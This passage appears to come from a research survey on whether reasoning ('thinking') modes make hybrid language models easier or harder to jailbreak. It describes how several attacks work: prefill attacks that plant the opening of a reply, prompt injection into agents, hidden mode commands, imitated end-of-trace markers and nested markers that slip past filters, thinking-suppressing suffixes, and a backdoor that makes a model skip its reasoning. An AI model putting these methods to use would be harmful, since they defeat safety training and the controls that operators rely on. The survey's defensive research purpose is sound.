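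Some of the difference in these results may again come from traces. With thinking on, Pangu refused 86.2% of the plain requests, but the judge rated only 75.0% of its replies safe, so at least 11% of its replies were refusals that the judge rated unsafe. Harmful traces followed by refusals would produce this pattern. Qwen3-8B's results on plain requests show no such mismatch, but its traces could still have lowered its score under attack.

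The group also ran the templates on XSTest, where Qwen3-8B refused 42.8% of prompts without thinking and 34.5% with it. This fits the view that thinking makes Qwen3 more willing to answer in general. But both rates combine harmless and harmful prompts, so they don't measure over-refusal separately.

### Long traces and educational excuses

Yang found that about a third of the harmful replies from successful attacks mentioned "educational purposes". Most of the replies contained refusal phrases, which Yang takes to mean that the models usually detected the harm and answered anyway.

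That conclusion agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that most harmful replies follow a trace that identifies the danger. But Yang's phrase list is weak evidence for it, because the list includes "Hello!" and ordinary words such as "never", "cannot" and "is not". A match therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the danger.

Harmful replies also tended to have longer traces than safe ones. The length could be a result of complying, because a refusal needs little planning, while the trace for a detailed guide may include an outline. The correlation therefore doesn't show that long reasoning causes harmful answers.

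Harmful replies also don't always have longer thinking traces than safe ones. A later study by Yang, *Multi-Stream Perturbation Attack* (2026), mixed the words of a harmful request with words from harmless tasks, which makes the request harder to recognise. It tested three versions of this attack on three Qwen3 models and a DeepSeek model. Harmful replies had longer traces than safe ones in 8 of the 12 combinations of attack and model, and shorter ones in the other four. Under the simplest version, Qwen3-8B produced an average of about 4,900 characters of thinking before a harmful reply and 5,900 before a safe one. A rule that cut off long traces would therefore catch some attacks but miss others.

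### Adding a safety instruction

In the 2025 study, Yang also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. It adds the marker that opens a reasoning trace to the end of the user's message, followed by a short promise, written in the model's voice, to check first whether the request is safe and to refuse at once if it isn't. The model tends to continue from this text as if it had written it.

Yang compared this "safe thinking intervention" with two simpler defences. One is a plain-language instruction to answer safely. The other, re-tokenization, splits the attacker's text into unusual pieces to try to disrupt the attack. The table gives AutoDAN's success rates on AdvBench with thinking on, in percent.

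| Model | No defence | Safe thinking | Plain instruction | Re-tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.1 | 97.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.1 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 | 5.0 | 33.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 74.5 |

The intervention did not help on the smallest model. On Qwen3-8B, it stopped AutoDAN completely, whereas re-tokenization nearly doubled the attack's success rate. The comparison is approximate because the round percentages suggest that Yang tested the defences on only about 200 of the 520 prompts.

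The added passage raised the share of reasoning traces containing an explicit safety check from almost zero to 69% for Qwen3 and 55% for the commercial models. It also kept jailbreak success rates at or below 1.7% in 23 of 24 tests on the commercial models. The exception was ICA on DeepSeek's R1-0528, where the rate rose from 1.7% to 9.2%.

Yang didn't test the intervention on harmless requests, so some of its effect may come from making the models refuse too often. Yang also didn't redesign the attacks to defeat it. The intervention works because the model treats someone else's words as its own thinking, and attackers can exploit this too, as the next section explains.

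Wang and colleagues also tried a more conventional way to add a safety instruction, the system prompt. They tested two short ones with their six templates. The "role" prompt describes the model as a safe assistant that refuses harmful requests, while the "task" prompt gives the model the task of replying safely. They also tried adding three sample exchanges, either harmless questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. The table shows the percentage of safe replies from Qwen3-8B on AdvBench.

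| System prompt | Safe, off | Safe, on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 52.0 |
| Role | 98.8 | 90.8 |
| Role and harmless examples | 99.8 | 85.8 |
| Role and refusal examples | 96.9 | 77.6 |
| Task | 93.1 | 77.4 |
| Task and harmless examples | 97.8 | 72.5 |
| Task and refusal examples | 82.4 | 61.5 |

The role prompt alone narrowed the gap between the modes from 23.6 percentage points to 8.0. Qwen3-8B was much safer in thinking mode with this prompt than in non-thinking mode without it, so for an operator who needs thinking for difficult tasks, adding the prompt is a better option than turning thinking off. However, the relative gap widened: unsafe replies were about twice as common in thinking mode as in non-thinking mode before the prompt was added, and nearly eight times as common afterward (9.2% against 1.2%).

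Adding examples made thinking mode less safe in every case. Surprisingly, examples of refusals reduced safety the most. The researchers suggest that long reasoning interferes with the model's use of the instructions, but they didn't test this directly. Another possible cause is that the examples show replies without reasoning traces, which may be an unfamiliar format for a model in thinking mode.

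### Models that resist jailbreaks better with thinking

The effect of thinking on jailbreak resistance varies across open-weight model families. Li and colleagues compared ten hybrid models on two sets of prompts that together included 56 jailbreak techniques. Thinking made gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air more resistant, but it made openPangu-Embedded-7B and the Qwen3 models less resistant.

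This is some of the best evidence that the conflict comes partly from the models themselves, because all ten received the same prompts and the same judge scored them under the same rule. That rule can only bias the comparison against thinking, so the benefit of thinking for the four models is likely real and perhaps larger than reported.

The modes are harder to compare for the two gpt-oss models, which always do some reasoning, and for Seed-OSS, whose system prompt changes with the mode.

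The most effective techniques were much the same in both modes: role-play, GCG strings, and prompts that forbid refusals or dictate how the reply begins. One role-play prompt succeeded every time against Seed-OSS and openPangu, which are on opposite sides of the split.

Thinking may also make some attacks that require decoding more effective. On gpt-oss-20b in thinking mode, two techniques that combine base64 (text encoded as letters and digits) with other tricks raised the attack success rate about fourfold. A model must decode such a request before answering, and step-by-step reasoning could make decoding easier. So even a model that is usually safer when thinking may still be vulnerable to some attacks in that mode.

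Li and colleagues also added text imitating the start of a reasoning trace to the end of the user's prompt. This had little effect, although the same text is far more effective at eliciting harmful answers when placed at the start of the model's reply. Across all 32 models in the study, attack success rates rose by an average of 5.0 points without thinking and 2.8 points with it. With thinking on, a stronger version raised Qwen3-32B's rate on SorryBench only from 21.9% to 22.5%. The added text generally did not change which mode of a hybrid model was safer.

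### DeepSeek and Gemini

Most published jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's and Google's hybrid models give one result per model rather than one per mode.

Yang's 2026 study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and a DeepSeek model with thinking on and off, using requests from JailbreakBench. Yang identifies the DeepSeek model only by its price, but the date suggests that it runs both modes on the same weights. The strongest version of a word-mixing attack was more successful than the other attacks on DeepSeek in both modes and on Qwen3-Max with thinking on. It was among the most successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

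These results rank the attacks rather than the modes. Yang charts the success rates for each mode without giving the numbers, and doesn't discuss whether thinking helped or hurt Gemini or DeepSeek.

The attack also disrupts the thinking, which complicates any comparison. On Qwen3-4B, 17% of traces repeated themselves or reached the token limit without producing an answer. For the same version of the attack on DeepSeek, one table in the paper gives this rate as 8% and another as 3%. The tables also give different rates, 25% and 2%, for how often DeepSeek's replies became repetitive. At least one set of DeepSeek figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

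The US government's tests compared developers rather than modes, so they show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak but not whether thinking weakened them. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Werner (2025) reports in *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests and the US models with 8%.

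Tests of the later DeepSeek V4 Pro leave the same question open. CAISI ran the model at its maximum thinking setting. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak posing as a developer's test mode succeeded every time through DeepSeek's own service. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Because this attack always worked, changing the mode could hardly make the model less safe against it, but might make the model safer.

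For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a 99% success rate on 100 HarmBench requests, compared with 44 to 69% for three other attacks. The method targets thinking mode by drawing the model into very long reasoning. The study did not test Gemini in non-thinking mode, but it varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The attack worked best at low effort, and raising the effort did not reliably make the model safer. Li and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, again without separating the modes.

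None of these studies reports jailbreak success rates for both modes of a DeepSeek model from V3.1 onwards or a Gemini model from 2.5 onwards, so it is still unclear whether thinking makes those models easier or harder to jailbreak. Outside researchers could test this directly on DeepSeek's models, because the weights are open. Gemini 3 Flash is harder to test because it always does a little thinking.

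### Instructions hidden in an agent's data

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, ran four prompt injection attacks on Alibaba's Qwen-Flash in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Thinking raised the success rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The average for their own attack, Phantom, which imitates the markers of the chat template, rose from 79.7% to 88.5%. For ChatInject, an earlier attack of the same kind, it rose from 30.8% to 66.0%. Both exceptions were in the Slack setting, where the attacks already succeeded at least 90% of the time without thinking. Deng and colleagues suggest that reasoning made the agent better at carrying out the injected task but no better at spotting the deception. If so, non-thinking mode may appear safer partly because the agent more often fails at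 the injected task.

However, *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning improved security in a test of 34 models on attacks collected through an online game. The benchmark examines a single step of an agent's work, so a model's ability to complete a long task for the attacker should matter less. Results from a single model can also be unstable. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) switched thinking on and off in Qwen3-32B while testing a defence against instructions planted in an agent's memory. With thinking off, the attack succeeded in all 40 of the original runs but in none of the seven runs when Leong repeated the test.

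## Replies whose opening words the attacker writes

Thinking mode is usually safer than non-thinking mode when an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. This differs from direct harmful requests, where the hybrid models that Li and colleagues tested tended to be safer with thinking off.

### Why a response prefix differs from a prompt

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it. In a response prefix attack, also called a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first few tokens of the reply and the model continues from there. As Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe it, the model draws its first own token from

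P(next token | request, planted opening)

instead of P(next token | request). The model has no separate record of which words it wrote, so it treats the planted text as its own. The opening typically reads as though the model had already agreed to help.

The attack works because much of safety training affects only the first few tokens of a reply. A model can learn to refuse by making refusal words likely at the start, without learning to stop once a harmful answer is under way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) tested this by starting replies with progressively longer harmful text. The rate of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

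Li and colleagues point to a related gap in training. The training data contains many harmful user requests, which models learn to refuse, but few replies that start harmfully and then change course. Models therefore get little practice at rejecting words that appear to be their own.

Li and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical argument for why the position of the attacker's text matters. Attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, takes a weighted average of information from earlier text. Let U be the user's request, A the attacker's text and M the markers that open the assistant's turn. Then:

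attention output = α_U V_U + α_A V_A + α_M V_M

Here V is the information from each piece of text and α is its weight. Li and colleagues assume that the most recent text gets nearly all the weight. If the attacker's text is at the end of the user's message, the markers come after it, so the output is close to the harmless V_M. If the attacker's text opens the reply, it comes last, so the output is close to V_A.

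They call this a simplified proof, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Taken literally, the assumption would also mean that the model nearly ignores the user's request. The argument is better read as an illustration of how recent text could have an outsized influence.

In thinking mode, the attacker's opening words start the reasoning trace, so the model can still reconsider before it writes the final answer. In non-thinking mode, they start the answer, so the model may already have given harmful help by the time it reconsiders.

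In an example from Li and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b was asked for a fake review to damage a business's reputation. When the planted text opened the trace, the model checked the request against OpenAI's policy and refused. When the same text opened the final answer, the model wrote part of a plan before it recognised that the request was disallowed and refused.

### Attack success in each mode

Li and colleagues had a language model write openings that imitate the start of a reasoning trace, then began replies in both modes with the same text. The stronger of two versions raised the average attack success rate by 41.4 percentage points in non-thinking mode and 34.6 points in thinking mode.

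The non-thinking rate was 3.4 times as high under attack as without it, which implies a rise from about 17% to 59%. The thinking-mode rate under attack was 5.8 points lower, at about 53%. Working backwards gives a thinking-mode rate of about 18% without the attack, so thinking mode was roughly one point less safe than non-thinking mode before the attack and almost six points safer during it.

However, these averages cover all 32 models, including many that have only one mode, so some of the difference between the modes may come from differences between the models. The ten hybrids provide a better comparison, and for most of them thinking also limited the damage on most test sets.

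The clearest case is gpt-oss-120b on AdvBench, where the stronger attack had a success rate of 0% with thinking and 35.2% without. Across AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench, the non-thinking rate ranged from 9.5% to 35.2%, although the model was almost perfectly safe on all three in that mode when no attacker wrote the opening words. Since gpt-oss has no true non-thinking mode, this comparison is mainly between inserting text in the reasoning trace and inserting it in the final answer.

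Seed-OSS-36B had the largest increase, from 0.6% to 96.5%, even though it was one of the models that resisted ordinary jailbreaks better with thinking on. Strong results on one kind of attack therefore don't reliably predict strong results on another.

Thinking mode appears less safe than non-thinking mode on plain requests but safer against planted openings, and the scoring is unlikely to explain this reversal. Counting unsafe traces may explain some of the apparent disadvantage, but not the advantage, which is probably larger than the reported figures.

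Li and colleagues saw the same reversal between the separate Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507. The exception was Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, whose Instruct version was consistently safer than its Reasoning version. Differences in training could explain any of these results.

The better mode therefore depends partly on whether users can write the start of the reply. A company that runs Qwen3 behind its own website can prevent this, so the results for ordinary prompts matter more. If users can write the opening, turning thinking off may remove a useful safeguard.

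### Harmful traces that end in safe answers

In thinking mode, the planted text often produces a harmful trace but not a harmful answer. Li and colleagues published separate figures for nine models under the stronger attack on SorryBench. The table's first three columns of figures are percentages of all replies. The third is the rate of replies that were unsafe in either part minus the rate of unsafe answers. The last column gives the percentage of unsafe traces that were followed by a safe answer.

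| Model, in thinking mode | Unsafe trace | Unsafe answer | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Unsafe traces with a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.25 | 17.81 | 18.68 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.39 | 16.61 | 22.53 | 67 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.63 | 13.65 | 21.30 | 77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 33.08 | 20.11 | 18.89 | 57 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 38.83 | 20.10 | 23.69 | 61 |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B | 28.31 | 22.92 | 13.26 | 47 |
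| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 29.67 | 22.47 | 14.78 | 50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 10.59 | 8.43 | 6.77 | 64 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 4.23 | 7.41 | 3.07 | 73 |
| Average | 26.00 | 16.61 | 15.89 | 61 |

On average, about three in five unsafe traces ended in a safe answer. For four of the hybrids (the three Qwen3 models and GLM-4.5-Air), Li and colleagues also published the rates without planted text. Across these four, the attack raised the average rate of unsafe traces from 10.9% to 30.6%, but the rate of unsafe answers only from 10.8% to 17.0%. The share of unsafe traces that ended in a safe answer rose from about half to two thirds.

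This fits the idea that models can recover after a bad start. Alternatively, the planted text may push harmless reasoning over the judge's threshold without changing the model's answer. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and Li and colleagues show the matching non-thinking rates only in a chart.

A safe answer also gives no protection when the model has open weights, because an attacker who can insert text into the trace can read it too. Struppek and colleagues found that harmful traces from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were typically well organised, often with step-by-step instructions or working code. They therefore count such a trace as a successful attack even when a refusal follows it.

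By that standard, thinking helps much less for most of the models in the table. The benefit is more convincing for models whose traces usually stay safe too, such as Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, where the attack produced an unsafe trace in only 4% of replies.

### Repeated attempts and tailored openings

Li and colleagues tested a few standard openings. A determined attacker could try many, or write one for a particular model. Struppek and colleagues simulated such an attacker on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used 23 types of opening with five variants each, for 115 tries per request. A try counted as a success only if two judge models both rated the reply as strongly helpful to the attacker.

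Without a planted opening, DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave harmful help on 83% of requests within 115 tries, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most often. With planted openings, nearly every model gave harmful help on close to 100% of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six large models the researchers highlight, gave harmful help on 75%.

The position of the planted text also mattered a lot for gpt-oss-120b. At least one of the 115 tries succeeded on 25% of requests when the text opened the trace, and on at least 99% when it opened the final answer after an empty trace.

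That 99% isn't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' 35.2%, which is a rate for single attempts. Struppek and colleagues' best type of opening succeeded on about 92% of requests within five tries. If those tries were independent and equally effective, each must have succeeded at least 40% of the time on average, so the two studies' results are closer than the 99% and 35.2% suggest.

When the attacker planted text in the final answer, gpt-oss-120b became less capable because it answered without its reasoning trace. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. This loss probably matters little for harmful requests that need only factual knowledge, which make up most of the test set. It could make answers less useful for harmful requests that need expert reasoning, but Struppek and colleagues did not test those.

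Tailored openings considerably weaken the case for thinking mode. An opening that imitated how gpt-oss-120b usually begins its reasoning trace succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the model's MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points. The researchers created it without extensive experimentation. Against Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general-purpose one.

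Much of the protection that Li and colleagues measured may therefore apply only to openings that don't match the target model's habits. They used the same openings for every model. A fairer test of which mode of a hybrid model is harder to break would use openings tailored to each mode, but nobody has published one.

### Training against planted openings

Larger models are not generally more resistant. Struppek and colleagues found similar attack success rates across sizes within most model families, and among Alibaba's 2507 Thinking models the larger ones were more vulnerable. This suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

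Better training can help, though unevenly. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a defence by planting the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply. Across five models, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate stayed at or below 5.5% for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, so the other two models must have averaged at least 46%. The paper concludes that some models may still need training specifically on planted openings.

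The three models with the best results have no thinking mode. The same training might not work on a reasoning trace, where a model must be able to discuss a harmful request before refusing it.

### Commercial models

A company that hosts a model can prevent users from writing the start of a reply. Some companies allow it because it has ordinary uses, such as making a model reply in a fixed data format or stay in character.

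Li and colleagues tested their attack on seven commercial models, using two interfaces for DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives attack success rates in percent and the change in percentage points, with the largest AdvBench increase first.

| Model and interface | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, attack | AdvBench, change | XSTest, no attack | XSTest, attack | XSTest, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
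| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8 | 83.8 | +83.1 | 0.0 | 73.0 | +73.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5 | 75.8 | +74.2 | 1.0 | 66.5 | +65.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat prefix | 1.7 | 59.6 | +57.9 | 0.0 | 45.0 | +45.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, text completion | 40.6 | 93.5 | +52.9 | 53.5 | 92.0 | +38.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5 | 7.3 | +4.8 | 2.5 | 12.0 | +9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
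| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

(The paper's text attributes the rise from 0.77% to 83.85% to Gemini 3 Pro, but its table gives those figures for Gemini 3 Flash.)

Through DeepSeek's text-completion interface, the model failed on about two fifths of AdvBench requests even without an attack. This interface is meant for filling gaps in text or code, and the researchers' code sends each request as raw text instead of a chat message. The model may therefore not respond as a chat assistant, so the 93.5% is not due to the planted opening alone. The chat-prefix interface better isolates the opening's effect, and the increase there is still 58 percentage points.

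For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AdvBench increase is about eight prompts out of 520. Claude and the GPT models mostly refused outright, whereas Grok's service returned errors from a separate safety system. Sonnet 4.5's result shows that a model can resist attacker-written openings even when the interface accepts them.

The GPT results are harder to interpret. The researchers sent the attack as an assistant message, but a service may treat such a message as a finished turn and have the model start a new one. If OpenAI's service did this, the test didn't plant an opening, and the models' low rates are weak evidence of how they would handle one.

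Li and colleagues don't compare thinking and non-thinking modes for any of these models. Their text-completion test used DeepSeek's non-thinking model name. Thinking can't be turned off completely in Gemini 3 Flash, so having some ability to think evidently didn't protect it.

### Which services accept a response prefix

On earlier Claude models, Anthropic's guidance allowed users to write the start of the reply, called a prefill, only with extended thinking off. With a fixed thinking budget, Anthropic requires the last assistant turn to begin with a thinking block, and according to its *Claude API errors*, the service rejects the latest turn if the user has edited its thinking blocks. An attacker therefore couldn't simply write the start of Claude's reasoning, and had to use non-thinking mode to write the opening of a reply. Li and colleagues' result for Sonnet 4.5 almost certainly describes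 non-thinking mode.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. Opus 4.6 launched without it on February 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Claude 4.6 and later models, along with Mythos Preview, return an error if a request ends with a partial assistant reply. Anthropic recommends using system prompt instructions or structured outputs instead.

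This change removes the attack in both modes, including on models such as Opus 4.6 that can still answer without thinking. On models that always have thinking enabled, an attacker using the normal interface can neither plant the opening of an answer nor turn thinking off.

Some older models still accept a prefill. Anthropic's Chinese-language guide *使用 Messages API* demonstrates this with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and had scheduled Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to retire in June, so the 4.5 models are probably the only ones left on its own service that accept a prefill.

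DeepSeek still offers the feature as a beta setting that forces the answer to start with the user's text. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* also describes a second field that supports the feature in thinking mode, so DeepSeek, unlike Anthropic, doesn't limit it to non-thinking replies.

LiteLLM is software that connects programs to many AI services. Its documentation, *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as letting users write the start of a model's reply, though among Anthropic's models only the older ones still allow this. Li and colleagues also name Alibaba Cloud as a company that offers this feature.

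Restrictions on hosted services don't protect models with public weights, because someone who downloads Qwen3 or DeepSeek V3.1 controls the whole input and can insert text into the reasoning trace or the answer.

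## Attacks that force a switch between modes

The operator of a hybrid model may choose a mode partly for safety, perhaps turning thinking on for Claude Opus 4 or off for Qwen3. A forced mode switch overrides that choice, making the model think or skip thinking. Researchers have found several ways to force a switch, but most measured how much reasoning ability the model lost, and few checked whether it also complied with harmful requests more often.

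### Who can choose the mode

The operator has the most direct control over the mode, because its software writes the chat template. Qwen3 also gives users some control through commands they type into a message.

Ning and colleagues describe three ways a system can choose the mode automatically: the model decides for itself, a separate program called a router decides after reading the request, or the model switches partway through a reply when something in the text triggers the change. An attacker could try to influence any of these by making a request look easier or harder than it is. Claude's adaptive thinking has a similar weakness, since a plain instruction in the prompt can stop some models from thinking.

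Text written by other people can also reach the model through a web page, an email or a document. If the model treats that text like the user's own words, whoever wrote it may gain the same control as the user.

The design of the switch limits which mode an attacker can force. Qwen3 ignores users' mode commands when the operator has set enable_thinking to off, so users can turn thinking off but can't turn it on if the operator has disabled it. Turning thinking off mostly makes Qwen3 safer, at least on plain requests. On a model like Opus 4, the same design would let users switch to the less safe mode.

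### Mode commands in ordinary text

The simplest attack hides a mode command in ordinary input. An attacker only needs to be able to send text, and the attack works because Qwen3 reads mode commands from the same input as the conversation.

In *Prompt Injection and Mode Drift in Qwen3*, Olejnik tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model running locally, with its context window (the amount of text it can take into account) cut to 500 tokens. Olejnik repeatedly sent the same meaningless word and added the command to turn off thinking in one message. The model left its trace empty for that message and for several later ones that contained no command. Thinking returned only after many turns, apparently once the command had dropped out of the context window.

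This persistence results from Alibaba's documented rule that the model follows the latest command in the conversation, so it isn't a bug. But one hidden command can therefore affect many later requests. An attacker could also estimate the size of the context window by counting the messages until thinking returns.

An attacker can check whether the switch worked even if the service hides the trace, because thinking makes replies slower. When Olejnik asked for the capital of France, the model took 19.4 seconds and used 505 tokens with thinking, compared with 0.5 seconds and 12 tokens without it. In another test, the model got stuck in a loop repeating the closing marker, which could cause errors in software that expects one trace per reply.

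Olejnik worries most about applications that rely on the model's reasoning to validate a request or decide whether to use a tool. The tests show that users can control the mode, but they don't show that this makes Qwen3 less safe, because they included no harmful requests. Olejnik proposes stripping mode commands from user input and keeping the switch in the operator's configuration. A filter would also need to cover documents and web pages that the application passes to the model.

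Separating the modes more cleanly could make this attack more powerful. Wang and colleagues describe non-thinking mode in today's hybrids as a softened form of thinking. Their split model has some separate parameters for each mode, so an attacker's command would change which weights the model uses as well as the format.

Asking a model in plain language not to think is much less reliable than using a command it learned in training. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested plain-language requests on five reasoning models with no official switch. Four kept thinking every time, and the fifth, Marco-o1, skipped its trace on 56% of prompts. Even forcing an empty trace doesn't always work. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that start reasoning again after the empty trace, sometimes adding a second closing marker.

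### Imitating the marker that ends a trace

The software around a reasoning model treats text before the closing marker as the trace and text after it as the final answer. If an attacker can get the model to write that marker early, the software splits the output in the wrong place.

In *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, Cui and Zuo (2025) used text in the prompt to interrupt DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model continued reasoning from where it had left off, but in its final answer. Cui and Zuo call this "reasoning token overflow".

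*Process or Result?* (2025) reported an accidental discovery that giving R1 a mathematical word problem along with its own earlier reasoning about that problem could make it finish its trace and return no answer. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) shortened the text needed to cause this failure and suggested that the model was writing the marker that closes its reasoning too soon.

Cui and Zuo took reasoning traces from successful attacks and asked R1 to continue them, but it wrote nothing. When they added the marker that ends its thinking, R1 produced a coherent answer, so they concluded that the missing marker had caused the failure. This led them to try making the model produce the marker early, which took 109 tokens of injected text, compared with an average of more than 2,000 for the previous attack.

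The basic attack makes the model useless rather than dangerous. A programmer can limit the length of R1's final answer but not of its trace, so reasoning misplaced in the answer can use up the limit before the model reaches a solution. Cui and Zuo also built a jailbreak version, which moves harmful reasoning into the final answer. This makes the model less safe if the service hides traces, but if it displays them, as DeepSeek did with R1, the user could have read the harmful text anyway.

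The attacker needs to know which marker the service recognises. The marker that worked on DeepSeek's official service failed on two other companies' deployments of R1, which used a different one. Operators can filter known markers out of incoming text, but a simple filter may not be enough. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tests fake thoughts planted in requests to agents that handle customer data. One of its techniques nests one set of trace markers inside another to get past parsers and filters.

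A model that resists ordinary jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to text planted in its reasoning trace if it mistakes that text for its own reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) compared jailbreaks placed in the user's input with jailbreaks placed in the trace. Larger models distilled from R1 resisted the attack better than smaller ones when it was in the input, but not when it was in the trace.

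### Suffixes that suppress thinking

An attacker can also search for a string that makes the model skip thinking when added to the end of a prompt. The search resembles GCG, the gradient-based jailbreak described earlier, but has a different target. It looks for the suffix s that maximises

P(empty trace | request, s)

The attack doesn't change the model's weights, but the search requires access to them to calculate how each change to the suffix affects this probability. An attacker without the target's weights can run the search on a similar model and hope that the suffix also works on the target.

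In the talk *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*, Wu (2025), one of Zhu's co-authors, reports very high success rates with both direct access and transfer, but gives no figures. "Unthinking vulnerability" refers to how easily an attacker can make a reasoning model skip its trace. Wu's examples are questions that the model gets wrong without thinking, so they also concern accuracy.

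*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025), a survey of attacks on model reasoning, points out that this kind of attack also evades any defence that looks for harmful logic in the trace, because there is no trace to inspect. An operator could treat a missing trace as a warning sign. This would work well for a model that should think on every request, but poorly for one with adaptive thinking, which often skips the trace for legitimate reasons.

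### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. Zhu and colleagues' backdoor attack, BoT (short for "Break CoT", where CoT is chain of thought), makes a model skip thinking whenever the trigger appears. The attacker must be able to train the model, and could do this by publishing an "improved" version of a popular open-weight model or misusing a company's fine-tuning service.

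The method needs very little data. Zhu and colleagues took 200 examples, added the trigger to each request and deleted the reasoning from each reply. The trigger was an everyday question that a user might well add to a prompt. They mixed the altered examples with an equal number of ordinary ones so that the model would still think when the trigger was absent. They either fine-tuned the models directly on the examples or used preference training, which shows the model a preferred and a rejected reply to each request.

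The table gives percentages of test prompts. "Skips" means the model wrote no trace when the trigger was present, and "thinks" means it reasoned as usual when the trigger was absent.

| Model | Fine-tuning: skips | Fine-tuning: thinks | Preference training: skips | Preference training: thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 97.7 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 94.6 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 96.4 |
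| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 92.9 | 99.9 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| Marco-o1, 7B | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| QwQ, 32B | 94.7 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 99.4 |

The trigger greatly reduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy in mathematics. On MATH-500, adding it lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 93.0% to 25.0% and QwQ's from 87.0% to 35.8%. The 7B model's relative drop in accuracy was 3.2% on the easiest group of problems and 82.7% on the hardest.

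A hybrid model forced into its normal non-thinking mode would probably lose less performance than Zhu and colleagues' models, which were trained both to skip reasoning and to be extremely brief. With the trigger, their fine-tuned 7B model's replies averaged 18 tokens. Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers on MATH500 average nearly 1,000 tokens, which is plenty of room to work through a problem.

Three existing defences did poorly. A filter for out-of-place words caught most triggers made of random tokens but only 7% of the natural-sounding ones. A scanner for backdoored models had low detection rates when tested on 24 of them, and further training on 50 clean examples did not remove the backdoor. Operators therefore have to rely mainly on getting weights from a source they trust.

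None of the five models is a hybrid. The same backdoor might be even easier to plant in a hybrid model, which has already learned to connect a phrase with an empty trace, so the attacker would only need to add another phrase.

Zhu and colleagues tested models on mathematics and coding, but not on harmful requests. A model that can no longer solve hard problems is less reliable, but it may refuse to help with a weapon at least as often as before.

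### When skipping the trace makes a model safer

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, forced six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to think less or more than usual, and did measure safety. They tried three strategies:

- ZeroThink starts the reply with an empty trace.
- LessThink starts it with a complete but very short trace, which says that the request needs little thought.
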